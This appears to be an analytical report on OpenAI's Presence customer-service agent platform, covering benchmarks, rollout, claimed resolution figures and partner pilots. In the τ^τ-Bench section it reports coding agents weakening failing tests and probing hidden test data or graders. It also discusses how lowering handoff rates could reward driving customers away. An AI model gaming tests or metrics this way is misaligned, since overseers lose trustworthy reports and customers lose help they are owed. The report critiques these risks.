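The English airline and retail tests still contained the invalid tasks, which lowered their scores. None of these figures is a pass^k score. An agent with an 83% success rate on every task would succeed eight times in a row about 23% of the time. That figure would be higher if its failures were concentrated in a few tasks, as GPT-4o's were.

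The bank test is much harder. In March 2026, the best single-attempt score was 25.5%, and the best pass^4 was 13.4%. By the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, which reports the firm's own measurements, listed Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, closely followed by Grok 4.6. The leading score had doubled in nine months, but the best agent still failed almost half the tasks. A four-rule refund policy is closer to the retail test than to the bank test with its 698 documents, which is a good argument for giving each agent one narrow job.

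If the refund company offers support by both text and phone, it should run its test scenarios on each. In *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completed 85% of 278 tasks by text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% even with clean audio. Barres, a researcher at Sierra, noted in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that answer without extended reasoning.

### Releasing the policy and reading the logs

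OpenAI's help page for Presence describes a staged release, in which the customer and the installers monitor results as they bring the agent into production. The page doesn't give sizes or durations for the stages. The refund company might begin with 5% of its cancellation calls and leave the rest to staff. A small first stage limits the damage from a common fault but will often miss a rare one. If a fault affects one call in 200, there is only a 39% chance that it will appear in the first 100 calls. The company would need about 600 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

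Suppose that after two weeks the session logs show unusually many customers asking for a person, and most of them bought their plans in September. The logs also show that the agent prompts these requests by offering a refund and then withdrawing it, because it describes the new 30-day rule before looking up the purchase date. The simulations missed this because the simulated customer in that scenario accepted the correction politely.

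The logs work well here because annoyed customers leave a visible trace, but other failures leave little or none. If the agent tells a customer that she is owed nothing when she is owed $60, and she thanks it and hangs up, the log records a short, friendly call without a handoff. A call that the customer abandons halfway can look similar. OpenAI has not publicly explained how Presence counts such calls, but a simple measure of resolution could count both as successes. People who have stopped calling because of an earlier bad experience do not appear in the logs.

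The company can find some of these cases with other checks. It could calculate what each cancelling customer was owed and compare that with what the agent paid, whether or not anyone complained. It could check whether callers who hung up rang again within a week or disputed the charge with their bank. It could also have staff review a random sample of calls, including those that seem to have gone well.

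### Codex's proposal and the pull towards fewer handoffs

In this case Codex, which investigates the logs through a plugin for Presence, might propose that the agent check the purchase date before mentioning a refund. The agent would then stop making false promises to the September customers, and fewer of them would ask for a person.

Handoffs would also fall if the agent asked customers to explain their problem once more before transferring them, because some would give up. SiliconANGLE reported that the signals Codex uses include how often an agent routes requests to people, and OpenAI presents a 15-point fall in handoffs on its own phone support line as an improvement. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that Codex proposes changes that make customers give up. But the handoff rate would fall after either change, so a company that rewards a lower rate could approve the wrong one without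 noticing.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 calls end in a handoff, and 120 of those callers need a person. If an update cuts handoffs to 100 for the same calls, at least 20 callers who need a person will not reach one, even if the update removes every unnecessary handoff. To find those callers, the company would have to review calls that stayed with the agent. It could also set a minimum standard for necessary handoffs and reject any update that falls below it, however much the overall rate improves.

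*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) is the closest public test of whether Codex can make such changes well. The researchers gave coding agents a business's records, a simulated client to question and a limited budget, and had them build customer-service agents. The agents that Codex built with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 22.0% of the hidden test conversations, averaged over 53 projects. Those built by the best coding agent passed 23.9%, and versions written by an expert who knew the answers passed 82.2%. Codex's agents did much better in retail (59.2%) than in banking (9.0%).

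Many of the failures came from poor investigation. On the largest banking task, each coding agent opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest. When only the client knew some of the requirements, the coding agents rarely asked about them. Projects in which they asked at least four questions scored about 0.50 on average, compared with 0.16 when they asked none. Guidance from people can also help. In one telecom experiment, a one-line hint about the design raised the score from 31% to 67%.

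This is indirect evidence about Presence. The coding agents had to build a whole service from scattered records, while Codex in Presence suggests changes to an agent that engineers have already set up. The test also ended before any agent had live customers. The findings about self-testing apply more directly. In six runs, all with a tool called Kimi Code, the coding agent weakened a failing test instead of fixing the agent it was building. Depending on the tool, 17% to 42% of runs included an attempt to find hidden test data or probe the grading system, though none succeeded. The refund company should therefore keep its expected results where Codex cannot edit them. Otherwise, a proposed change could pass because Codex had changed the test's expected refund to $70.

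### Testing against the live version, approval and rollback

OpenAI says teams can test each proposed change against the version in production. The refund company could run both versions through the same 20 scenarios ten times each. If the live version passes 180 of its 200 runs and the new one passes 186, chance could easily explain the difference. The company would learn more by comparing the results for each scenario. The new version should do clearly better with September customers and no worse with anyone else, and any new failure in the risky scenario would be a reason to stop.

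The customer's own team then approves the change. OpenAI promises "human approval governing every change" on its product page, but does not say who on the team should approve or how much evidence they should see. For this change, the person responsible for refunds is a better choice than the engineer who ran the tests, because the decision is mainly about how the business treats its customers. If Codex produces many proposals a week, the approver may start to accept them without reading the conversations behind them. A short record of the problem, the exact change, the results for each scenario and the sessions that prompted the change would help the approver make a careful decision more quickly.

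An approved change goes out in stages, as the original policy did. If the change causes problems, the company can return to an earlier version, provided its deployment includes rollback. Rollback does not recover refunds the agent has already paid or correct what it has told customers, so the company also needs a list of the calls the faulty version handled.

The company also has to choose the right version to restore. The last version that worked without complaints might be the one from September, which would refuse refunds the company now owes. To avoid this, the company could keep the current policy separate from the agent's other instructions, or mark every version with an outdated policy as unsafe to restore. Each saved version should include the tools, guardrails and model settings as well as the instructions. A new model can change the agent's behaviour even if the refund policy stays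 the same, so the company should rerun the same scenarios whenever the model changes.

### What the logs contain and who may read them

To improve the agent this way, the company must store conversations that customers may consider private. The log of a cancellation call could include the customer's name, address, payment history and reason for cancelling, such as an illness or a lost job. OpenAI's contract with each company sets how these logs are handled and how the system removes or masks sensitive information.

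These terms affect how well the improvement process works. Codex needs the purchase date to find the September problem, but not the customer's name, so masking every personal detail would hide the cause. Replacing the name with a fixed code would still let a reviewer see that the same person called twice. Keeping logs for only 30 days would limit the harm from a security breach, but a customer may ask for a partial refund eleven months after buying the plan, and the company would have no record of what the agent promised her. The contract also needs to cover recordings of phone calls, since a transcript can contain words the agent misheard.

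The people with access might include support managers, outside reviewers, OpenAI's engineers and staff from the firm that installed the system. A buyer should ask which of them can see the original conversation instead of only the masked version, and whether Codex processes the text before or after masking.

The "generalized insights" that OpenAI takes from every deployment for its research are harder to define. An insight could be a harmless finding, such as that agents should check a purchase date before they discuss refunds, or something closer to the conversations themselves, such as a set of rewritten examples. OpenAI publishes general commitments about business customers' data, but on its help page for Presence it refers buyers to their own contract and security documents instead. Even if those commitments apply, they may not cover the insights, because a lesson without names or original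 wording may no longer count as the customer's data. The refund company would need its contract to define what OpenAI may derive from the logs, whether that includes material for training models, and whether OpenAI may keep it after deleting the conversations.

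## OpenAI's own phone support line: the deployment with published results

OpenAI has published results for only one Presence deployment, its own English-language customer support line at 1-888-GPT-0090. The line is part of a support operation that OpenAI had begun to automate by September 2025.

### OpenAI's support before Presence

OpenAI (2025) described that operation in *Improving support with every interaction at OpenAI*. The company had hundreds of millions of users and received millions of support requests a year, and it wanted each conversation to improve later ones. It divided the work into three parts. "Surfaces" are the places where people get help, such as chat, email, phone and the product itself. "Knowledge" is the guidance behind the answers, which OpenAI revises based on real conversations. "Evals and classifiers" measure quality. OpenAI used classifiers, which are programs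 that sort text into categories, to check replies for tone, correctness and adherence to policy.

Support staff played a large part in developing the software. They picked out good and bad conversations to turn into tests, proposed new classifiers and built small automations themselves. The software began as a simple question-answering program and later gained the ability to do things such as handle refunds and invoices and look up incidents.

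In a companion post from the same day, OpenAI (2025) described an assistant that helped employees find out what customers were complaining about. Classifiers sorted millions of support tickets by product and theme, and GPT-5 summarised them. When businesses slowed their adoption of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other software, the assistant traced the slowdown to a bug in the set-up process.

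Much of Presence is already recognisable here, although in Presence, Codex studies the logs and proposes changes to the agent. Neither post gave a resolution rate or satisfaction score, so the figures OpenAI published in 2026 have no 2025 baseline. OpenAI has not said when 1-888-GPT-0090 opened or when Presence began to run it.

The support line is easy to confuse with 1-800-ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes as an experimental way to talk to ChatGPT by phone. In July 2026, OpenAI's list of its authentic phone numbers still contained only 1-800-ChatGPT, so customers could not use it to confirm that the support line was genuine.

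### What callers can and cannot get

According to OpenAI's help page *AI phone support*, people can call one number from the United States and Canada and another from Australia. Callers must be at least 13 but don't need a ChatGPT account. The agent handles product questions, account support and general troubleshooting.

The phone line does not accept privacy requests, copyright or trademark disputes, or reports of illegal content, fraud or hacked accounts. Callers with these problems have to use an online form or OpenAI's support chat. OpenAI warns callers that if a call ends early, they should not assume the agent has opened a case.

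In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that the agent verifies callers, uses account context and takes approved actions, and that the company had reduced "human handoffs". In early December, however, the help page described a more limited service that could not connect a caller to a live agent, start an escalation or guarantee a follow-up. OpenAI may have removed transfers after July, or it may count sending a caller to the support chat, where a person might join, as a handoff. It has not explained the difference, which affects how to read both of its percentages.

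OpenAI may keep recordings and transcripts of the calls and use them to train its models, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in the audio. When its 1-800-ChatGPT service began, however, a spokesperson said OpenAI was not training on those calls (Brice, 2024, *OpenAI says it’s not using voice data or transcripts of calls*).

OpenAI also separates support conversations from the caller's phone number, and says it therefore cannot retrieve or export the conversations. This gives callers some privacy but prevents them from getting a copy of what the agent told them.

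### How a real-time voice agent works

Many voice agents use one program to transcribe the caller's speech, a language model to write a reply, and a third program to read it aloud. Each step adds delay, and the transcript loses the caller's tone and hesitations. A speech-to-speech model avoids this by taking in and producing audio directly. OpenAI offers such models to developers through its Realtime API. In 2025, OpenAI said the API had made its own voice support possible.

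The agent also has to judge when the caller has finished speaking. A simple method is to wait for about half a second of silence, but a caller reading out an invoice number may pause longer, and the agent will interrupt. A longer wait prevents some interruptions but slows every reply. If the caller interrupts the agent, the software has to stop the audio and remove the unheard part of the reply from the model's record of the conversation. Otherwise the model may treat an instruction as given when the caller never heard it.

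People in conversation usually answer each other in well under a second, and a few seconds of silence on the phone can make a caller think the line has gone dead. This limits how much the model can reason before it answers, because a reasoning model works through a problem by generating text that the caller never hears. If it generates 100 words a second and needs 500 words of reasoning to work out why a payment failed, the caller waits five seconds for the answer to begin, or seven if the agent also makes two account lookups that take a second each.

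Engineers can hide some of the delay by having the agent say that it is checking, or by having a fast model keep talking to the caller while a slower one works on the problem. The fast model might then promise a refund before the slower one finds that the customer isn't eligible. OpenAI's general help page for Presence allows for such a mix of models, but the company has not said how it configured its own line. The gap between voice and text agents in the tests described earlier suggests that the configuration matters.

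OpenAI gives more detail about Retell AI, a company that builds phone agents with OpenAI's models. During a call, the model requests lookups and actions, and Retell's software carries them out in the customer company's systems. When a case needs human judgment, the agent briefs an employee, answers the employee's questions and checks that the employee is ready before connecting the caller. After the call, when a slower response keeps nobody waiting, a separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads the transcript and records the outcome.

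### The three claims

OpenAI made these claims about its own line in July 2026:

- Within weeks, the agent "met or exceeded" the benchmarks OpenAI uses to grade the quality of frontline human support.
- It "now resolves 75% of inbound issues without human assistance".
- The Codex improvement process, working with OpenAI's launch team, reduced handoffs to people by 15 percentage points in 10 days.

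OpenAI has not named the benchmarks behind the first claim or published the scores, though the benchmarks may resemble the checks for tone, correctness and policy that it described in 2025. An agent can also meet a benchmark written for staff and still do worse than they do. If OpenAI expects its staff to score at least 80 out of 100 and they average 92, an agent that scores 81 meets the benchmark but is clearly worse. SiliconANGLE therefore went further than OpenAI when it reported that Presence had matched the response quality of help desk representatives.

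The second claim means that the agent resolves 750 of every 1,000 issues without a person's help. The third means 150 fewer handoffs per 1,000 issues than before the change. Those 150 are not in addition to the 750, and OpenAI has not said how many of them the agent resolved.

The relative size of the improvement depends on the starting handoff rate, which OpenAI has not given. If every unresolved issue led to a handoff, and 75% was the resolution rate just after the 10 days, handoffs fell by more than a third, from 400 per 1,000 to 250. If they started at 600 per 1,000, the same 15-point drop would have cut them by a quarter, and the rest of the improvement would have to come from later changes.

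Some news reports changed OpenAI's claims. SiliconANGLE reported that Presence processes about 75% of OpenAI's inbound support requests, but the figure is the share of issues that the agent resolves, rather than receives, on the English-language phone line. It excludes chats and emails. CXM's *OpenAI’s Landmark New AI Agent Platform, Presence, Bets On Guardrails and Compliance* dated the fall in handoffs to "the first ten days", but OpenAI wrote only that the fall took 10 days, which could have been at any time before the announcement. A fall in the first days of service would be less impressive, because a new agent usually has obvious faults that are quick to fix.

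CXM and Help Net Security also wrote that the agent resolves 75% of calls, where OpenAI wrote "issues". The two rates can differ. If the agent fixes a login problem on a customer's third call, it has resolved the customer's one issue but only one of the three calls.

### What OpenAI left out

To judge the last two claims, a buyer would need several things that OpenAI has not published:

- the number of calls and issues;
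- the handoff rate before the 10 days;
- the definition of "resolved";
- the share of callers who contacted support again about the same problem;
- the share who hung up before getting an answer;
- customer satisfaction;
- results for a comparison group, such as similar callers who reached a person or an earlier version of the agent.

The number of issues measured determines how much of the fall could be chance. If handoffs fell from 40% to 25%, and OpenAI measured 100 issues before the change and 100 after it, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, so the true fall could be as small as 2 points. With 2,000 issues in each period, the margin would be about 3 points. OpenAI receives enough support requests to make 2,000 plausible, but it has not said how many come by phone.

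Even with a large sample, handoffs can fall because callers start asking easier questions. Suppose the agent hands over 20% of simple issues and 80% of difficult ones. If half the issues are simple, the overall rate is 50%. If a new ChatGPT feature brings in more basic questions, so that three-quarters of the issues are simple, the rate falls 15 points to 35% without any change to the agent. OpenAI could have ruled this out by randomly sending some calls to the old version during the same 10 days. It may have done so, but it has not reported such a comparison.

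OpenAI credits the fall to Codex's improvement process "working with our launch team", but has not said how much of the work the team did. A customer with a smaller team might get slower results from the same software.

Satisfaction needs its own measurement because, as the Taobao experiment suggested, callers can get their problems solved and still dislike the service.

### How the definition moves the rate

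The definition of "resolved" can change the headline figure by more than the 15 points that OpenAI reports for handoffs. Take 1,000 invented issues on a phone line that can transfer callers to a person:

| What happened | Issues |
|---|---|
| The agent solved the problem and the customer did not need to return | 560 |
| The agent gave an answer, but the customer contacted support again within a week | 90 |
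| The customer hung up before the agent finished | 100 |
| The agent sent the customer to a web form or support chat | 120 |
| The agent transferred the customer to a person | 130 |

A company could report any of these resolution rates from the same calls:

| An issue counts as resolved if | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not transfer the customer | 870 of 1,000 | 87% |
| It also did not send the customer elsewhere | 750 of 1,000 | 75% |
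| It also finished its answer | 650 of 1,000 | 65% |
| The customer also did not return within a week | 560 of 1,000 | 56% |
| As above, but leaving out customers who hung up or whom the agent sent elsewhere | 560 of 780 | 72% |

The last two rates use the same 560 successes. Leaving some issues out of the total can be reasonable, because an agent that isn't allowed to handle copyright disputes hasn't failed when it directs someone to the right form. But a company should report how many issues it leaves out, because those customers still didn't get the help they called for.

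The first definition is especially weak for OpenAI's line as the help page now describes it. If the agent cannot transfer anyone, every call ends without a transfer, so OpenAI's 75% must come from another test or from a time when transfers were possible. OpenAI could, for example, have used a language model to judge each transcript, as Retell does to record outcomes, or checked whether the customer later needed a person's help in another channel.

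OpenAI may find it difficult to tell when someone calls again, because it separates conversations from callers' phone numbers. It could link calls through the caller's account when the agent has verified the caller, but the line also serves people without accounts.

OpenAI had released no newer results for the line by early December 2026, and its product page for Presence omitted the July figures in August. The company has also published results for businesses that build agents with its models. Retell reports resolution rates above 80%, while the title of OpenAI's *Richpanel helps companies automate 50% of support in 30 days*, from November, uses a different measure. Automating half of support could mean that software handles half of all requests from start to finish or does half of the work. These percentages don't show whether OpenAI's line is better or worse than either company's agents,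 and the same caution applies to the rates that Sierra, Decagon and Salesforce advertise.

### Users' complaints

Customers have published many complaints about OpenAI's automated support, but the detailed ones concern email and support tickets. OpenAI has not said that Presence runs those channels, so these complaints are not direct evidence about the phone agent. The complaints still matter to callers because the phone agent sends people with serious problems to other parts of the same support operation.

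The fullest account is Iglovikov's *OpenAI's Support Is an AI*. Iglovikov maintains open-source image software. In April 2026, OpenAI emailed him an offer of six months of ChatGPT Pro, but he could not activate it. In four email replies signed "Mayumi", OpenAI Support listed general reasons why a promotion might fail. It never confirmed whether OpenAI had added the benefit to his account, even after he asked for a yes or no, and in its last reply it ignored his request to escalate the case.

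Iglovikov received four polite replies, but none solved his problem. He concluded that he was writing to an AI, partly because the third reply included the phrase "this is automatically reviewed by our system". That phrase may refer to his application rather than his emails, and a person pasting in standard text could also have written the replies.

Others describe an escalation that seems to lead nowhere. In *OpenAI support not responding*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer reported suspicious activity on an API account on 2 July. The customer gave a bot all the information it requested and was still waiting for a person 15 days later. The customer in *API access blocked ~1 month* had received a prompt refund of the card charges, but the account remained blocked. OpenAI had twice marked the case as escalated to a specialist, and every reply still appeared to be automated.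 A ChatGPT Plus subscriber gave a similar account in *Has anyone successfully had a support case reviewed by a human?*

Such threads cannot show how common these failures are, because people whose problems are solved rarely write about it. One user in *Why are support cases and feedback threads being closed?* did report that support had always solved their problems, though cases that needed a person took longer.

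The phone agent sends a caller with a hacked account to OpenAI's support chat. According to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*, a virtual assistant answers the chat first, and a person may join if it cannot resolve the issue. The caller may therefore have to explain the problem to two automated systems before reaching anyone who can investigate it, and the delay could cause harm. OpenAI has not published how long this takes or how many callers give up.

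## BBVA Mexico, SoftBank and IAG: the companies testing Presence

The three outside companies OpenAI named at launch had made much less progress with Presence than OpenAI had with its own phone line. OpenAI wrote that the Spanish bank BBVA was "exploring" voice support for everyday banking in Mexico, the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank was "testing" customer conversations in Japanese, and Insurance Australia Group (IAG) was "exploring" support during events such as severe weather. By early December 2026, neither BBVA nor IAG had reported a launch or any results, and OpenAI had published no results from SoftBank's test.

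### BBVA: everyday banking by phone

BBVA gave 3,300 employees ChatGPT accounts in May 2024 and later raised the number to 11,000. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the bank would extend the accounts to all 120,000 employees. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) reported about 100,000 users. In Peru, more than 3,000 employees were using an internal assistant that had cut the average time to handle a query from about seven and a half minutes to one.

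An employee can catch a bad answer from such a tool before it reaches a customer. BBVA's virtual assistant, Blue, which also runs on OpenAI models, deals with customers directly, without that check. According to the business newspaper El Cronista, BBVA México has replaced the touch-tone menu on its phone line with Blue, which asks callers what they need and takes about 30 seconds to direct them to the right place. The newspaper later reported that Blue had recorded more than 20 million interactions and generated more than 7 million actions.

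An AI already answers BBVA's phones in Mexico, so a Presence agent would have to do more, though neither BBVA nor OpenAI has said what. The obvious step would be to handle the caller's request during the call, for example by blocking a lost card, instead of transferring the caller.

That makes identity checks more important. Customers who call through BBVA's app are already identified. Everyone else, according to El Cronista, goes through a simpler check based on the number they are calling from, their date of birth and the last two digits of their PIN. Two digits allow only 100 combinations. If the bank permits three attempts, a fraudster who knows a customer's birth date and can fake the phone number has about a 3% chance of guessing the digits. With stolen details for 1,000 customers, the fraudster would get into about 30 accounts. This check may be acceptable for directing a call, but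 it is too weak for an agent that can move money.

Mexican banking rules require stronger authentication for riskier operations, such as payments to other people, so a Presence agent would probably need several levels of access within one call. It could give a branch's opening hours to anyone, read out a balance after a basic check, and ask for approval in the app before making a transfer. Authentication is harder when a customer's phone and wallet have been stolen, because she needs the bank to act at once but can't approve anything in the app. The agent could block her card on fairly weak evidence, since wrongly blocking a card does limited harm, but it should require much stronger proof before sending a new one to a different address.

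BBVA is a "design partner" for Presence, meaning it helps shape the product while OpenAI is still developing it. BBVA's *Artificial Intelligence* news page describes software that looks for customers' needs and complaints in more than 220,000 calls a month between Mexican customers and the bank's remote relationship managers. These calls could also supply realistic scenarios for testing a voice agent, if the bank's privacy rules allow it, but BBVA has not said that it uses them this way.

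The bank has talked a great deal about AI since July without mentioning Presence. Its news page lists dozens of projects from April to mid-November, and none of the summaries mentions the product. José Luis Elechiguerra, the new head of BBVA México, said in October that the bank wanted to lead the "agentic era" but also had to protect its data and systems (El Economista, *Nuestro objetivo es liderar la era de la IA*, 2026). An AI agent made a real card payment for BBVA in July, but Fuentes (2026), in *La IA toma el control de tus apps bancarias*, explains that this was a European trial with Visa and not a service generally available to customers.

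BBVA is also working with other suppliers. In October it joined a project led by Meta and Sierra, a competitor to Presence, to create a common protocol for dealings between AI agents and businesses. None of this suggests that the bank has dropped its project with OpenAI, and large banks often take more than a few months to launch a new system for customers.

### SoftBank: natural conversation in Japanese

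SoftBank is a customer and business partner of OpenAI and, through its parent group, a major investor in it. In February 2025, SoftBank Group (2025) announced that its telecoms company planned to automate more than 100 million workflows with OpenAI's technology. SoftBank and OpenAI then set up a joint venture, SB OAI Japan, which launched that November to sell a packaged version of OpenAI's products to Japanese companies (SoftBank Group, 2025).

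Some of this work was in daily use before Presence existed. In a February release from SoftBank (2026), Colin Jarvis, who leads OpenAI's forward deployed engineers, said the companies had together "deployed agent workflows" that would increase revenue for SoftBank's main business and the joint venture. He did not say what the agents did or give any figures.

SoftBank also has its own alternatives. Its subsidiary Gen-AX sells X-Ghost, an AI phone operator for contact centres. TelecomTV's *SoftBank advances B2B AI with Gen-AX, OpenAI* describes X-Ghost as holding natural spoken conversations around the clock. Another subsidiary makes Sarashina, a language model that SoftBank (2026) promotes for its command of Japanese. SoftBank is therefore well placed to judge whether Presence speaks Japanese better than a local product. It also has a commercial reason to want Presence to do better, because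 the joint venture might sell it to other Japanese companies.

OpenAI has described SoftBank's test only as "natural Japanese-language customer conversations". It has not said whether the callers are real customers, which part of the business they are calling, or whether the agent can take any actions.

Written Japanese is probably not the main obstacle. In tests by Yano and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on customer-service tasks in Japanese as in English. Speech adds other problems, the best known of which is politeness. Company staff use respectful verbs for what the customer does and humble verbs for what they do themselves. For example, "to look at" is *goran ni naru* when the customer looks and *haiken suru* when the employee does. An agent that asks a customer to check her bill should say *goran kudasai*. If it builds the request from *haiken suru*, she will understand it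 but may find it rude.

The right form also depends on which company a person belongs to. An employee adds *-san* to a customer's name but drops it when telling that customer about a colleague, so an agent passing a call to a colleague named Ms Tanaka should refer to her as Tanaka. A grader that checks only whether the agent found the right bill would miss both mistakes. SoftBank would need Japanese-speaking reviewers, or a grader that such reviewers have checked for this purpose.

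Other features of spoken Japanese can also lead an agent to take the wrong action. Listeners often say *hai*, the usual word for "yes", just to show that they are following. If an agent reads out the terms of a new phone contract and the caller says *hai* after each one, the agent must not take this as agreement. It should finish reading, ask directly whether the caller accepts the contract, and wait for the answer.

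Word order also causes trouble, because a Japanese speaker can put the negative at the very end. *Kaiyaku shitai* means "I want to cancel", but *kaiyaku shitai wake ja nai* means "it's not that I want to cancel". An agent that mistakes a pause after *shitai* for the end of the sentence would understand the opposite of what the caller meant. *Ichi* (one) and *shichi* (seven) also sound alike on a poor line, so staff often say *nana* for seven, and an agent could do the same when it reads back an account number.

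### IAG: insurance claims after a storm

IAG announced its agreement with OpenAI on 27 July 2026, five days after the launch, and neither company mentioned an earlier joint project. iTnews' *IAG sets hefty AI budget for next financial year* reported that the insurer already had more than 2,000 employees using AI in claims, fraud and customer service, and had set aside about A$200 million for AI over the coming year. In iTnews' *IAG drives AI more deeply across its operations*, an IAG executive said the company was "not approaching this as swapping humans for tokens".

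Storms bring in far more claims than an insurer's usual staff can handle. *IAG bets on agentic AI where conduct risk is highest* (Libatique, 2026) reports that extreme weather led to 264,000 insurance claims across Australia in 2025, half of them from Cyclone Alfred. That November, IAG (2025) told investors it had received more than 10,000 claims in under three weeks of storms, mostly for hail damage to cars and property.

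IAG has described the agent's job in two ways. Julie Batch, who runs its Australian retail business, said the first focus would be "high volume natural perils", the industry's term for events such as storms and floods, which suggests the agent would talk to people whose homes have just flooded. In iTnews' *IAG turns to OpenAI Presence for faster disaster claims response*, a spokesperson said agents would help customers lodge simple claims unrelated to disasters, so that staff could help the people affected by one. Both accounts can be true if the agent helps storm victims only indirectly, by shortening the queue.

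The indirect approach is safer, but it can absorb only so much of a surge. Suppose, for illustration, that IAG's staff can take 1,000 claims calls a day and normally receive 900, of which 400 are simple. A storm then adds 600 calls a day:

| Who takes the simple calls | Calls left for staff each day | Backlog after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| The agent, which passes a quarter of them to staff | 1,200 | 2,000 |
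| The agent, which completes all of them | 1,100 | 1,000 |

The agent helps a great deal here, but it can never take more than the 400 simple calls. If the next storm brings 2,000 extra calls a day, the backlog will grow by at least 1,500 a day. IAG may eventually want an agent that handles storm claims, because it could take on more work as a storm grew.

It would also have much harder conversations. A caller might be standing in a wet kitchen on a bad line, with background noise like that which caused problems for agents in the billing tests. She might mention in passing that water has reached the fuse box or that her father has nowhere to sleep. An agent built only to fill in a claim form needs to recognise that these problems matter more than the form and pass the call to a person immediately. But the staff who would take that call are busiest during a disaster. An escalation rule that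 works in an ordinary week could leave the most urgent callers on hold unless IAG keeps some employees free for them.

Even sorting the calls can be difficult. A customer who reports a stained ceiling may have a burst pipe, which is an ordinary claim, or storm damage. The cause can decide whether the insurer pays, because some home policies cover rain that comes through the roof but exclude floodwater. If the agent asks, "So it was a flood?" and a tired caller says yes, the session log contains an answer that could count against her. The agent should ask her to describe what happened and let a claims specialist decide whether she is covered.

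*In the eye of the storm*, by the law firm Allens, noted that Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, had singled out claims handling in 2024, and predicted that ASIC's attention to it would continue. An insurer that gave thousands of flood victims the wrong answer would have to explain itself to ASIC as well as to its customers.

IAG was still at an early stage at the time of the announcement. Libatique wrote that IAG had decided to deploy voice agents in its claims operations, but the spokesperson told iTnews that work with OpenAI had so far centred on designing the system and that nothing was live. *IAG partners with OpenAI to explore agent-based voice solutions* (Musselwhite, 2026) reported that delivery should begin between July and December 2026, the first half of IAG's financial year. In August, IAG's chief executive still described helping with disaster claims as the first aim. No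 launch had been reported by early December, a few weeks before the end of the target period.

### "Battle-tested" and "proven"

OpenAI called Presence "battle-tested" and "proven" in the same post that described its outside customers as exploring and testing it. Fagan's objection on launch day still overstated those customers' progress. It said that IAG was "piloting" agents, when the insurer had not got beyond design work, and that BBVA was "testing" voice support, when OpenAI had said only that the bank was exploring it.

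In its defence, OpenAI points to its years of deploying agents with customers, and its history with BBVA and SoftBank partly supports this. Blue talks to large numbers of BBVA's customers, and Jarvis said that agents were already at work at SoftBank. OpenAI has also published accounts of companies that build support agents on its models, including Retell AI and Richpanel, although these companies use its developer interface rather than Presence.

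These cases are good evidence that OpenAI's models can work in customer service. They are weaker evidence for Presence, because much of what it adds is the layer of policies, guardrails and tests around the model, and other companies may have built that layer themselves. For example, BBVA said in July that AI assistants had cut handling times in its Italian and German contact centres by more than 15%. The assistants use OpenAI's models, but BBVA's own platform supervises them and controls what they can access, so their success shows little about how well OpenAI's guardrails would perform in the same job.

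OpenAI could fairly say that it has tested Presence on its own phone line and that its engineers have learned from earlier projects. But a buyer would reasonably take "battle-tested" to mean that several companies had run the product with real customers, including under difficult conditions. OpenAI has not named any outside company that has done this.

Two of the three customers also have reasons beyond the product's quality to support it. SoftBank's parent has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success, and in May BBVA became a founding partner of the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI set up to install AI in other organisations. Their interest in Presence may still be sincere, but a favourable result from IAG would be more independent evidence.

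The launch post has three customer quotations, while OpenAI's product page for Presence has four. News coverage has named only BBVA, SoftBank and IAG, so it is unclear whether the extra quotation comes from a new customer. A quotation also does not prove that a customer has a working service. BBVA's praises the collaboration but describes a voice agent that the two companies are still designing.

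## Frontier, Workspace Agents and ChatGPT Work: how Presence differs from OpenAI's other agent products

With Frontier, Workspace Agents, ChatGPT Work or Presence, a company can have an AI agent work in its software. The four products differ mainly in who sets up the agent and whom it serves. Developers can also build their own agents through OpenAI's API. In February 2026, OpenAI listed BBVA among dozens of customers that had piloted the approach behind Frontier, its platform for managing agents. It later announced the bank's work on Presence as well. OpenAI released Workspace Agents in April, ChatGPT Work on 9 July and Presence on 22 July.

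### Frontier: managing many agents

Frontier is for companies that expect to run many agents. One agent might forecast sales, another might check invoices, and a third might come from an outside supplier. Without a common platform, each needs its own connections to the company's systems. Frontier gives them shared access to data stores, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications. It also provides tools for evaluating their work and a place for them to run code.

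Each agent also has its own identity, much like an employee's login. The company's systems can recognise the agent, limit what it may do and record its actions under its own name. OpenAI says on its Frontier product page that the same access management covers employees and agents.

In one of OpenAI's examples, agents investigated failed hardware tests by searching logs, documents and code, which cut the time needed to find a cause from about four hours to a few minutes. Customers don't talk to agents like these, but Frontier isn't limited to such work. Three weeks before Presence launched, HP was extending Frontier to customer service and employee workflows, according to *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations* (Abdullahi, 2026). OpenAI's partners for Frontier also include Sierra and Decagon, which sell customer-service agents that compete with Presence.

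OpenAI first offered Frontier to a limited set of customers and has not published its price. Engineers from the OpenAI Deployment Company work with the customer's team to design the system and run the agents.

Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had dreamed of one platform for creating and managing all of an organisation's AI tools. It is unclear how far the later products fit that plan. OpenAI's launch posts for Workspace Agents and Presence don't mention Frontier.

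### Workspace Agents: built by employees

Workspace Agents grew out of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files. An employee describes a recurring job, and ChatGPT drafts an agent for it. The employee then connects the necessary apps, tests the agent and shares it with colleagues, who use it in ChatGPT or Slack. The agent can also run on a schedule.

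OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) quotes an early tester, the software company Rippling. A sales consultant there built an agent, without help from engineers, that researches accounts and posts briefings on deals. Salespeople used to spend five or six hours a week on this work. OpenAI chose the testimonial, so this one capable employee's success doesn't show what most employees will manage.

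The builder has to decide whose account the agent uses. If each person connects their own account, the agent can reach only what that person already can. If the agent uses a shared account, everyone who can run it may be able to read or change things through that account. Agents in Slack must use shared accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* therefore recommends using a service account (one that belongs to a program rather than a person) and giving it only the access the agent needs.

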